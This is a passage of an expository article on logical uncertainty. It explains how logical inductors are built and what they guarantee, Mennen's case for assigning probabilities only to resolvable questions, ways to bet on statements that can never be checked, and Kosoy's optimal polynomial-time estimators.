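1. **List the traders.** No algorithm can tell from the text of every program whether it runs in polynomial time. The construction instead pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and cuts the program off if it exceeds the limit. A program that has not produced a valid order by then makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list, and only the first n traders trade on day n.
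2. **Cap their budgets.** Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any possible world. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so one of its copies has a budget large enough never to interfere with its trades.
3. **Combine them.** Multiply the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^−(k+b), and add everything up to make the orders of a single "trading firm". With these weights, the firm can lose at most $2 in total. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and can lose no more than $2 on all the others.
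4. **Find prices at which the firm cannot profit.**

The fourth step looks circular, since the firm's orders depend on today's prices, and today's prices must account for the firm's orders. A sentence can even refer to its own price, as in "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.50". At any price below 0.50 the sentence is true and its shares are too cheap, while at 0.50 or above it is false and they are too expensive. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, no price would stop them trading. If an order instead varies continuously with price, it must be zero at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells.

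With many sentences, the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a solid cube of any finite dimension to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Here, each point of the cube is a list of prices for the finitely many sentences the firm might trade today. The map raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, stopping at 1 or 0. At a fixed point, the firm buys shares only at a price of 1 and sells them only at a price of 0, and these trades can't make money in any world.

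For example, suppose one trader orders 0.7 − p shares of A when the price is p, so it buys below 0.7 and sells above it. A second trader, with more money, orders 2 × (0.4 − p) shares. Together they order 1.5 − 3p shares, which is zero when p is 0.5. At this price the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. The price lies between the two valuations, closer to the richer trader's.

The exact fixed point might involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one where the firm's gain is at most 2^−n dollars in every world. The firm gains less than $1 over all the days, so it doesn't exploit the market. By the third step, no efficient trader does either.

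This algorithm is not specific to arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic sentences could be replaced with arbitrary code numbers, so that the deductive process outputs only facts such as "number 8517 is false". The prices would still come to reflect the patterns among the theorems of PA. If the program released theorems of ZFC instead, the prices would come to reflect the patterns among the theorems of set theory.

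### What the prices are guaranteed to do

The proofs of these guarantees all use the same general argument, that some efficient trader could exploit the prices if they lacked the guaranteed property. The simplest guarantee is that the price of every sentence converges. If the price of A kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below $0.40 and sell it above $0.60, making at least $0.20 each time.

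If the underlying theory is consistent, the limiting prices also form a coherent distribution. Demski's random construction already had a computable approximation with coherent limiting beliefs, so the advance is in how the prices behave at finite times.

If a program can write down the nth theorem in a list in time polynomial in n, a logical inductor's price for that theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though PA cannot prove this in general. PA can still prove it for any particular input, because a record of the run serves as a proof. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is short even if the run would take longer than the age of the universe. For large enough n, a logical inductor prices this sentence near 1 by day n, long before the deductive process confirms it.

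To see why, imagine a trader that buys a share in the nth theorem whenever its price is below 0.99, waits for the proof, and looks for another underpriced theorem. It never has more than $1 at risk, and every purchase earns at least a cent. If the market underpriced infinitely many theorems, the trader's profit would be unlimited. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced theorem after theorem without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had proved it.

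Inductive coherence, the condition from the same research group described earlier, also ensures early belief in such theorems. Logical induction implies that condition and is stronger. If the theory proves that exactly three of the seven sentences in each group on a quick list are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3, even while nobody can tell which three. The same holds for any bounded linear relationship between the truth values of sentences, as long as a program can write the relationships down efficiently.

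Logical inductors also have the guarantee about the digits of pi that inductive coherence lacks. Suppose the theory can settle every sentence in a quick list, and a fraction p of them are true. Suppose also that no efficient selection rule, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite sublist with a different fraction. The list is then pseudorandom to these rules, and the day-n price of the nth sentence approaches p. If the prices kept falling well below p, a trader could profit on average by buying whenever they did, because a fraction p of its shares would pay out.

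The paper's example uses digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing the digits is infeasible after the first few. If the digits at these positions are as unpredictable as they seem, which nobody has proved, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10. The result concerns an infinite list of digits, so it doesn't show that 0.10 is the right price for any one of them.

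### Calibration and its exceptions

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements it considers 80% likely turn out to be true. A logical inductor has this property in the long run on a quickly generated list of sentences that the theory can prove or disprove, provided that the fraction of true sentences among those it prices near 0.80 converges.

The fraction of true sentences may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on, where every sentence in a block makes the same claim, that some very remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should price every sentence at 0.50. But each block contains at least 90% of all the sentences up to that point, so when it ends, the fraction of true sentences is either at least 90% or at most 10%, depending on whether the block's claim is true. The reasoner's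 prices therefore look badly calibrated at the end of every block, although no better prices were available.

In cases like this, the theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. The average error converges to zero if the predictions are far enough apart for an efficient algorithm to learn each outcome before the next prediction is due. A billion copies of the same question don't test an agent's judgement independently.

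### Prices for independent sentences

A sentence's limiting price is above 0 if the theory cannot refute it and below 1 if the theory cannot prove it. The price of an independent sentence therefore converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

To prove the first half, suppose the price of A approaches 0 although the theory can't refute A. A trader starts with $1. It buys one share when the price is below 1/2, a second when the price is below 1/4, a third when it is below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but it accumulates an unlimited number of shares. Since the theory can't refute A, some possible world always makes A true, and in that world the trader's net worth grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the assumption that the prices form a logical inductor.

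If A is independent, this trader never collects any money. The definition of exploitation counts gains in any world that the released theorems have not ruled out, including worlds that no proof will ever rule out. Someone who thinks a bet is meaningless unless it can eventually be settled could reject this part of the definition. Whether prices for independent sentences are useful is a separate question.

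Garrabrant and colleagues also prove bounds on how extreme the limiting price can be. Let k be the length in bits of (roughly) the shortest program that prints A. If the theory cannot refute A, its limiting price is at least C × 2^−k, where C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. If the theory cannot prove A, the limiting price is at most 1 − C × 2^−k. The bounds are stronger for simpler sentences, but they are still weak. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the lower bound is about C × 10^−301.

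The criterion doesn't determine where in this range the price ends up. Suppose no axiom contains the symbol b, and a logical inductor's price for b approaches 0.3. We can define a second market by swapping b and "not b" in every sentence before looking up its price. Any trader that exploited the second market could make the same swap and exploit the first, so the second market is also a logical inductor, but its price for b approaches 0.7. In the explicit construction, the price depends on arbitrary choices such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, which determines how much money each one has. Two agents could both satisfy the criterion and disagree forever about the continuum hypothesis.

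The number is partly arbitrary, but it isn't 0, so an agent can adopt an independent sentence A as an axiom. The agent divides the price of "A and B" by the price of A to get its price for B assuming A is true. The adjusted prices form a logical inductor for the theory with A added. An agent whose deductive process releases theorems of ZFC can therefore add either the continuum hypothesis or its negation and keep all the guarantees.

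Some theories, including PA and ZFC, have infinitely many axioms. If an agent started from pure logic and gave each new axiom an independent probability of one half, the probability that all of them were true would be 0. A logical inductor's limiting prices instead give the whole list a positive probability, as long as the axioms are consistent and a program can list them. One could therefore obtain a logical inductor for PA by starting with no axioms of arithmetic and conditioning on the axioms of PA.

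### Consistency and halting

If PA is consistent, a logical inductor for PA learns to expect no contradiction within any computable bound on proof length. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and consider the statement "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols". This statement is true for every n, and PA can prove it by checking all strings up to that length, so it is resolvable rather than independent. These theorems can be listed quickly, so the price of the nth one on day n approaches 1. For large n, the agent is nearly certain by day n that no contradiction will turn up within f(n) symbols, even if f(n) exceeds the number of atoms in the universe.

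But the sentence "PA is consistent" covers proofs of every length. PA can't prove it, so its limiting price is below 1, and logical induction doesn't guarantee that the price is even high. The released theorems are always consistent with some worlds in which PA has a "contradiction" whose length is a nonstandard number, larger than every ordinary whole number. The agent can confirm every bounded case and still assign some probability to these worlds.

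Logical inductors are compatible with Sawin and Demski's theorem because they stay unsure of some true Π1 sentences, such as the consistency of PA. Most mathematicians are much more confident that PA is consistent than the criterion requires, and they have reasons that a list of released theorems does not supply, such as an understanding of what the axioms mean.

An algorithm that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would also assign high probability to all the bounded statements, but it would be wrong about inconsistent theories until then. By contrast, if a list of inconsistent theories can be generated quickly, a logical inductor's day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find.

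The results about halting have the same structure. Each row of the table concerns a list of programs that an efficient algorithm can write down, though the programs themselves may run extremely slowly.

| Programs on the list | Claim about the nth program | Price on day n |
|---|---|---|
| All of them halt | "It halts" | Approaches 1 |
| None of them halts, and the theory proves this for each one | "It halts" | Approaches 0 |
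| None of them halts, whether or not the theory can prove it | "It halts within f(n) steps", for any computable f | Approaches 0 |

If a program runs forever but the theory can't prove that it does, the limiting price of "it halts" is above 0, but the price of "it halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0. The agent stops expecting the program to finish within any length of time it can specify, without becoming certain that the program will never finish.

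These results don't contradict Turing's theorem, because they apply to lists on which all the programs behave the same way and guarantee good prices only after some unknown day. On a list that mixes halting and non-halting programs unpredictably, a logical inductor may do no better than to price each program by how often programs on the list halt.

### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of logical inductors as "abysmal". They give no exact figure because the time depends heavily on the order in which their algorithm lists the traders and the fractions, but much of it goes into the search for prices. Suppose the firm's orders mention 100 unrelated sentences. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to assign truth values to them, and the algorithm has to check each candidate list of prices against every one of these assignments. Even if it only considered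 prices in whole cents, there would be more than 10^200 candidate lists. It also has to simulate a growing number of traders and keep each one within its budget.

One can reduce the computation required by narrowing the definition of "efficient", which weakens the criterion. A market that only has to withstand traders whose algorithms take on the order of n² steps could run faster, but it could miss patterns that take longer to detect. The 2016 paper leaves open how a logical inductor's running time trades off against the speed at which its prices converge.

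However fast the algorithm runs, no computable bound can tell an agent how long to wait for the prices to become accurate. Suppose there were such a bound. For any sentence A and any margin of error, it would give a day after which the price of A stays within that margin of 1, provided that A is a theorem. An algorithm could then decide whether any sentence is provable:

1. Search for a proof of A. If one turns up, A is provable.
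2. At the same time, work through smaller and smaller margins, and look for a day after the bound on which the price of A is still too low. If one turns up, A is not provable.

One of the searches always succeeds. If A is provable, the first search finds a proof. If A is not provable, its limiting price is below 1, so for a small enough margin the price is too low on every sufficiently late day. But no algorithm can decide provability in PA, because such an algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem. Therefore, the bound can't exist.

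The proof depends on unprovable sentences never reaching a price of 1. An agent that sees a price of 0.97 has no general way to tell whether the sentence is a theorem whose price is still rising or an independent sentence whose price will stay there.

### Objections and open problems

The most serious objection is that the criterion doesn't constrain prices over any finite stretch of time. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices to 0 on day 23, or on every one of the first billion days. A bounded agent has to act on a particular day, and it can't tell whether today's prices are any good from knowing that they will be excellent in the limit. The criterion rules out an approximation that gives the googolth digit a 99% chance of being a 7 and makes the same sort of mistake about similar digits forever, but it allows the mistake about this one digit.

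Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They list 17 properties that they or earlier writers wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty and argue that their algorithm has the first 12, though they allow that readers may disagree about properties that hold only in the limit or whose errors shrink slowly. They see the derivation of so many properties from a single criterion as evidence that it captures part of what good reasoning is. This is a reasonable argument for the criterion as an ideal, but a weaker argument that an agent with an hour to think should try to imitate it, because the derived properties share the criterion's limitation.

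The five remaining properties include certainty in the limit about every true Π1 sentence, which logical inductors lack, as the case of PA's consistency shows. They also include practical efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. A logical inductor doesn't choose which sentences to work on, so most of its traders' computation may go to sentences that make no difference to the agent. Logical induction therefore doesn't resolve Savage's complaint that the theory of probability ignores the time and effort that thinking takes.

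The paper leaves the last two properties unresolved. One is Glymour's problem of how old evidence can support a new theory, and the other is how to answer questions about impossible situations, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Mathematicians can answer such questions sensibly, but in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. An inductor's price for a refutable sentence approaches 0, so prices conditional on that sentence eventually carry no useful information.

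The closest comparison to logical induction is Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. His ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run it, but it provides a standard for judging practical methods. Garrabrant and colleagues intend logical induction to play a similar role for reasoning about logic, and they prove a formal connection between the two. If the language contains symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on that the axioms do not mention, these can represent observations. The limiting prices then give every finite sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. These limiting prices are not computable, although the prices on any given day are.

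A decade later, logical induction is still a reference point for reasoning about unproved statements. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, discusses it alongside programs that decide whether to cooperate by searching for a proof within a fixed limit. Such a program uses only whether the search succeeded, so it treats a statement it narrowly failed to prove the same as one with no evidence for it. *Math for AI safety* presents a logical inductor's prices as one way to assign intermediate probabilities.

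## Whether a statement that can never be checked needs a probability

A logical inductor for ZFC assigns a probability to the continuum hypothesis, but no theorem of ZFC will ever settle whether the hypothesis is true. It is not obvious what an agent with limited time would use this probability for. Perhaps it has no use, and a bounded agent needs probabilities only for questions that it knows in advance some finite computation would answer.

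Alex Mennen argued for this in *Logical uncertainty and Mathematical uncertainty*, a June 2018 post on the forum LessWrong that the wiki entry *Logical Uncertainty* lists among its references. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Physics appears to be computable. Given the laws and a full description of a situation, a computer with enough time could work out what happens next.
2. So if an agent is unsure what will happen because it lacks mathematical knowledge, and not because it lacks physical knowledge, some finite computation would remove its uncertainty.
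3. For practical purposes, an agent only needs to know what will happen in the real world.
4. Therefore it only needs probabilities for resolvable questions.

Mennen illustrates this with cryptography. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message can find out what it says by trying every key, so the question of what it says is resolvable, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptographers often express a system's security as a claim about all key lengths, for example that every efficient algorithm's chance of success shrinks towards zero as the keys get longer. The standard axioms might not settle such a claim. But the sender uses keys of one particular length, and only needs to know whether a program of limited size can break those keys in a limited time.

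Suppose the keys have 256 bits, and the sender is worried about programs of up to a million bits that run for up to 2^80 steps. Testing every such program on every key would take about 10^301,131 steps. Nobody will ever run this computation, but it is finite, so the question is resolvable.

Mennen hopes that ignoring all but resolvable questions would also make better methods possible. There is no computable bound on how long an agent must wait for a logical inductor's prices to become accurate, but the proof of this relies on sentences that the theory can't prove. The proof doesn't apply to resolvable questions, because the agent can run the computation to find a date by which the answer will be known. Mennen suggests opening the market for a sentence only after the deductive process has proved that the sentence is resolvable. He concedes that this change alone would not improve the prices.

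### What the physical premise covers

The known laws of physics seem to let a computer predict any finite experiment to any required accuracy, including experiments on Shiraishi's grids of particles. ZFC cannot settle whether one of these systems is frustration-free, but that property concerns grids of every size. A laboratory can only build a grid of one size, which a finite calculation can test.

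The premise is about what happens by a given time, not what will ever happen. "This computer will display an error within a century" can be resolved. If the computer had unlimited memory and never broke down, "this computer will display an error at some point" would be a Σ1 sentence, so it would be provable if true but might not be refutable if false.

Mennen treats Σ1 sentences and their Π1 negations as a borderline case. He tentatively concludes that agents don't need probabilities for them either, because the physical world does not seem able to compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. That conclusion is hasty if the agent cares whether something will ever happen.

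### General theorems as shortcuts

In the comments on Mennen's post, a reader objected that general theorems help an agent answer concrete questions faster. For example, a program that counts the possible orderings of 100 objects one at a time would have to count to about 9.3 × 10^157. The question of which digit its output starts with is resolvable. An agent that knows that n objects can be ordered in n! ways (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) can calculate in a fraction of a second that the digit is 9. An agent that ignored general statements would lose to one that used them, even if they competed only on resolvable questions.

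One reply in the discussion was that "n objects have n! orderings" can be checked for any particular n. This is true but doesn't help much, because the agent wants the formula for cases that are too large to count. Another reply was that an agent can rely on a general statement without giving it a probability. For example, a trader in a prediction market could use the n! formula to bet on one concrete question after another. If the formula kept working, the trader would get richer and have more influence on prices, and the market would never need a price for "for every n, n objects have n! orderings".

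This works for rules that an agent can test many times, but some decisions come up only once. A commenter in another forum discussion, *How, exactly, to deal with logical uncertainty is an unsolved problem, no?*, argues that the designer of a long-lasting security system needs to estimate the probability that P = NP, the claim that computers can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time.

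Strictly speaking, the designer doesn't need to know whether P = NP. If P = NP but the best algorithm takes n^1000 steps, breaking a 256-bit key with it would take 2^8000 steps, while trying every key takes only 2^256. And if P ≠ NP, a fast attack on keys of this length could still exist. But a designer who became confident that P = NP would have good reason to worry about practical attacks, and could reach that conclusion without considering every possible attacking program.

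Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, discuss similar claims about the past. No future observation will directly reveal whether Bob committed a crime, but the claim is still useful because it correlates with things people may observe, such as whether evidence turns up or office supplies go missing after someone hires him. Likewise, a probability for P = NP can summarise what an agent expects about many resolvable questions.

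Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC doesn't make any new statements about whole numbers provable. An agent's opinion of the hypothesis therefore gives the agent no reason to expect one result from a program instead of another. The consistency of ZFC does affect what the agent should expect, because it implies that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will never find one.

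### Goals with and without a time limit

Whether an agent can ignore the distant future depends on its goals. Suppose an agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward one step away is worth 99% as much as the same reward now. It has to choose between two contracts:

- Contract A pays 1 unit per step until a certain program halts, and nothing after that.
- Contract B pays 0.9 units per step forever.

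One unit per step forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 units today, so contract B is worth 90. Suppose a quick test on a faster computer shows that the program doesn't halt within its first 1,000 steps. Contract A is then worth at least 100 × (1 − 0.99^1000), or about 99.996 units, so the agent should choose it. The probability that the program halts later hardly matters, because everything after step 1,000 is worth only about 0.004 units.

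A more patient agent has to look further ahead, but still only a finite distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 459 is worth less than 1% of the total. With a factor of 0.999999, the same is true after about 4.6 million steps.

In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalise this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. They call a goal uniformly continuous if, for any margin of error, there is a number H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps receive scores within that margin of each other. They prove that, for every such goal, an algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples that it can bound in advance.

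Discounted rewards satisfy this condition, but the goal "never enter the forbidden room" doesn't. Two histories can agree for a billion steps before one of them enters the room, which changes its score from 1 to 0. Yang and colleagues had already shown that no algorithm can give the same guarantee for the general class of goals written in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements containing words such as "always" and "eventually".

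Now suppose the agent doesn't discount and wants the highest average reward per step over an unlimited future. Contract B averages 0.9. Contract A averages 1 if the program runs forever and 0 if it ever halts, even after a trillion years, because a finite number of payments doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps. The agent should therefore choose contract A only if it is more than 90% confident that the program never halts.

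If the program searches for contradictions in ZFC, the choice depends on the agent's confidence that ZFC is consistent. The agent needs a probability for a statement that can't be resolved, or at least some other way to choose a contract.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) finds a similar contrast for agents with limited information about the state of their environment. It cites a 1999 result that, for both discounted and average rewards, no algorithm can always decide whether some infinite plan achieves a given score. With discounted rewards, an algorithm can still calculate the best possible score to within any chosen margin by looking only at long finite plans. The paper proves that with average rewards, no algorithm can do this for an agent that observes nothing.

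Discounting doesn't make every decision computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) analyses AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. Finding a policy within a given margin of the best one is undecidable. With discounting, an algorithm can produce guesses that eventually settle on a near-optimal policy, but the agent can't generally tell when they have settled. This is because AIXI's beliefs depend on which programs ever produce a given output. An agent that considers only programs with a fixed time limit avoids the problem.

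The distant future can matter even to an agent that might be destroyed. An agent with a constant 1% chance of being destroyed at each step has the same expected reward as an immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.99. But if the risk falls quickly enough, the agent has some chance of surviving forever. Mennen's conclusion is plausible for agents with deadlines or steady discounting, but it doesn't follow from rationality alone. Programs that reason about proofs about themselves raise a separate problem for it.

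### Bets that may never pay

Even if a probability is a willingness to bet, some statements that nobody can check may still have one, because bets on them can be settled in one direction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a bet that Bob is immortal, in which the bookmaker pays the winnings immediately and the customer must return them if Bob dies. A bet on the consistency of ZFC could work the same way. A customer might pay $0.95, receive $1 at once, and keep it unless somebody finds a contradiction.

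This arrangement has a problem if the customer discounts the future. If the discount factor is 0.99 per step, having to return $1 after step 1,000 costs less than $0.0001 today. A customer who was certain that somebody would find a contradiction, but only after a long time, would therefore still pay almost $1 for the bet, so the price would reflect how soon they expected a contradiction to be found rather than whether they thought one existed.

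Bets on more complicated sentences need a different design. Valuing a bet each day by checking the sentence for numbers up to some limit, and raising the limit daily, can keep giving the wrong value. For example, the claim "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true among the numbers up to 10, because 10 is at least as large as all the others. The same holds for every other limit, so the bet would be valued at $1 every day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule for updating the value can converge to the right answer for every sentence of arithmetic.

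They propose turning each bet into a game instead. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is equivalent to the claim that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n. The opponent names a number n, the holder of the bet names a pair of primes above it, and the bet pays $1 if a computer confirms the pair is correct. (In the full version, players can name several numbers at once.) If the conjecture is true, the holder can always win by searching upwards from n. If it is false, the opponent can win by naming a number above the last pair.

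Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh construct a market in which programs trade these bets and play the games. They prove that the price approaches $1 if some program can win the holder's side against every opposing program, and approaches $0 if some program can always win the opponent's side.

However, a sentence can be true even though no program can always win the game for it. Consider "for every program, there is a number s such that the program halts within s steps or never halts". This is obviously true. To win, the holder has to name a suitable s for whatever program the opponent chooses, and a program that could always do this would solve the halting problem. No program can always win as the opponent either, because the holder might have the right s stored in memory for the program the opponent chooses. The market's price for this sentence converges, but the theorem doesn't determine what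 it converges to. The method doesn't cover the continuum hypothesis, because no finite sequence of moves with whole numbers would test it.

Weatherson (2004), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, changes the rules of probability to allow for bets that never pay. In his example of a disputed murder case, a correct bet pays $1 plus interest when the truth becomes known. The truth may never become known, so it could be reasonable to pay at most $0.40 for a bet that the suspect is guilty and $0.30 for a bet that he is not. These prices are irrational under the usual Dutch book argument because the two bets together are worth $1. Weatherson, building on a point by Gilbert Harman, replies that the argument depends on the assumption that one of the bets will pay, which the bettor doubts.

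In Weatherson's version, a bet on "A or B" wins only when a bet on A or a bet on B wins. This matches intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" isn't automatically true. He proves that an agent's valuations of bets are coherent under these rules exactly when they obey modified probability rules, which allow "A or not A" to have a probability below 1. A logical inductor couldn't keep such prices forever, because its traders count the $1 that a share in A and a share in "not A" pay between them, even if nobody will ever learn which share pays.

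### What a probability of 0.7 could mean

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.7 to a sentence it knows is independent of its axioms. A realist would interpret this as 70% confidence that the sentence is true. For a sentence of arithmetic, "true" means true of the standard whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Gödel was a realist of this kind. In a 1951 lecture, he considered the claim that for every n there is a nonzero digit between the nth and the n²th digits of pi, and said that its probability approaches 1 as one checks more values of n. Boolos later asked how many values one would have to check before the probability exceeded 0.999. If the digits behaved like random draws, which nobody has proved, checking n = 2 would be enough. The next case, n = 3, would fail only if five particular digits were all zero, with probability 0.00001, and later cases would be far less likely to fail.

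One objection to realism is that people's use of the word "finite" may not pick out the standard numbers, because everything we say about finite numbers is also true in some interpretation that includes nonstandard ones. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed that physics could fix the meaning. Suppose time contains arbitrarily long finite sequences of events at least one second apart, but no infinite sequence of such events has both a first and a last member. "Finitely many" could then mean "no more than the events in some such sequence that has a first and a last member".

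Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, objects that the physical assumption itself uses the word "finite", so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the word has a definite meaning. (Franzen doesn't doubt this.) Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, agrees, but says he was addressing people who already believe the meaning is definite and are puzzled about how it could be. If the physical assumption is false, Field thinks we have to accept an indefinite meaning, and he adds that a Π1 sentence might then not be definitely true even if it holds for every genuine whole number.

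Realism is harder to defend for the continuum hypothesis. Franzen describes a common view that statements about whole numbers are definitely true or false, but that the idea of an arbitrary infinite set of whole numbers may be too indefinite to give the continuum hypothesis a truth value.

The 0.7 could also be a forecast of which axioms mathematicians will adopt. This suits people who think mathematicians are free to choose either answer to an independent question. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that existing prediction markets similarly often forecast whether somebody will prove a sentence rather than whether it is true. With a deadline, a bet on adoption can be settled like any other bet about human behaviour. But mathematicians might adopt a false axiom, or never adopt either the sentence or its negation. The forecast also can't help mathematicians decide which axiom to adopt.

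The remaining option is that a probability for such a statement means nothing. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) defines degrees of belief by the bets an agent would accept, and restricts its theory to decidable problems because a bet has no defined outcome without a proof or refutation. Mennen's proposal has the same effect. Someone who denies that the continuum hypothesis has a truth value may also need to change the rules of probability, because the rule that classical tautologies have probability 1 is connected to classical logic (Williams, 2013, *Probability and nonclassical logic*).

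An agent often doesn't know whether a sentence is independent, so it can't follow a policy of refusing probabilities only to independent sentences. Mennen's version avoids this problem by requiring proof that a question is resolvable before giving it a probability. The drawback is that the twin prime conjecture gets no probability, even though somebody might prove it next year. A mathematician deciding whether to work on the conjecture could instead estimate the probability that it has a proof of fewer than a billion symbols, since that question is resolvable.

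This substitute doesn't help the undiscounted agent choose between the two contracts, because that agent needs to know whether ZFC has any contradiction at all. Under the realist interpretation, the probability of a contradiction has a clear meaning as long as "finite" does. The case for assigning no probability is much stronger for the continuum hypothesis, because neither answer would change what any program does or which contract the agent should choose.

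## How a bounded agent estimates an answer and decides when to stop computing

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, uses a wager to show how a little arithmetic can give an agent a usable probability. A car drives past with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend bets that the number is composite. The friend offers odds of 10 to 1, so a $1 stake wins $10 if the number is prime. Dividing it by the 402 primes below its square root would settle the question, but few people can do that in their heads.

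The friend is bad at mental arithmetic and has probably never seen the car, so the offer is no evidence about whether the number is prime. The bet breaks even at a 1 in 11 chance that the number is prime, or about 9.1%. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N whole numbers near N is prime. The natural logarithm of 7614829 is about 15.8, so the chance that this number is prime is about 6.3%, and the agent should refuse the bet.

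But the number ends in a 9, so it is odd. Half of all numbers are even, and no even number of this size is prime, so this doubles the probability that the number is prime, to 12.6%. The agent should now accept. Ruling out any other prime factor p multiplies the probability by p/(p − 1), which is 3/2 for 3, 5/4 for 5 and 7/6 for 7.

| What the agent has checked | Probability that the number is prime | Average profit on a $1 stake |
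|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 6.3% | −$0.31 |
| Not divisible by 2 | 12.6% | $0.39 |
| Not divisible by 2 or 3 | 18.9% | $1.08 |
| Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 23.7% | $1.60 |
| Not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 27.6% | $2.04 |
| Not divisible by any prime up to 269 | 64% | $6.00 |

Kosoy stops trial division after 5, gets about 22% by rounding the density of primes down to 6%, accepts the bet and loses. The number is 271 × 28099. Since 271 is the next prime after 269, an agent that kept dividing would have been most confident that the number was prime just before it found the factor. The 64% estimate was still sound, because about 64% of the numbers near this size with no prime factor up to 269 are prime.

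### Estimators that no efficient rival beats

A single number is either prime or not, so it is not obvious what makes 27.6% the right figure for an agent that has divided by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and has no time for more. Kosoy's answer is to judge the method that produced the estimate by its record over a whole family of questions. The definition has three parts:

- For each size k, there is a stated probability distribution over the questions of that size that the agent might meet.
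- An estimator is a program that reads a question and outputs a number, in time polynomial in k.
- The estimator's error at size k is the average of (estimate − truth)², where the truth is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

An estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q, P's error is at most Q's error plus an amount ε(k) that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on. This means no other polynomial-time program is noticeably more accurate on large questions.

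An agent scored by squared error minimises its expected error by reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose the agent can't tell certain questions apart, and the answer to 27.6% of them is "yes". If it gives "yes" a probability of q on all of them, its average squared error is 0.276 × (1 − q)² + 0.724 × q². This is lowest when q is 0.276, where it is about 0.20. The error is 0.25 if the agent answers 0.5, and 0.276 if it answers "no" with certainty.

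Kosoy admits that the licence plate example doesn't strictly fit the definition, because polynomial-time algorithms can test whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator would give the right answer. A better example comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, there are families of questions for which answering 0.5 every time is optimal, meaning that no efficient method does noticeably better. This is a stronger reason for answering 0.5 than an agent has with the googolth digit of pi, where it gives even odds because it can't think of anything better.

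Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Kosoy proves that, under some technical conditions, they are calibrated and the estimate that either of two mutually exclusive properties holds is the sum of their separate estimates. The estimate that two properties both hold is the product of their separate estimates in some cases where knowing about one does not help an efficient algorithm predict the other. Any two optimal estimators for the same family and distribution also agree closely on average, whereas two logical inductors can disagree forever about an independent sentence.

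The theory also makes sense of some questions about impossible situations, which logical induction leaves unresolved. For example, if it is hard to tell whether a number has property M, the probability that it has property L given that it has M can be well defined even when the number lacks M.

Some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose that all questions of size k have the same answer, and that no efficient algorithm can compute it. A program that is given this answer as one extra bit for each size could answer every question. Kosoy shows that an estimator that is optimal among programs without extra bits must also do as well as programs given a fixed number of them. An optimal estimator for this problem would therefore have to be right almost every time, which contradicts the assumption that the answers are hard to compute.

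If estimators may receive a longer "advice string" for each size, every problem has an optimal estimator, in a slightly weaker sense that averages the excess error over a range of time budgets. The advice can be the best short program for estimating the answer. But finding that program may take a lot of computation, and for some problems no algorithm can find it.

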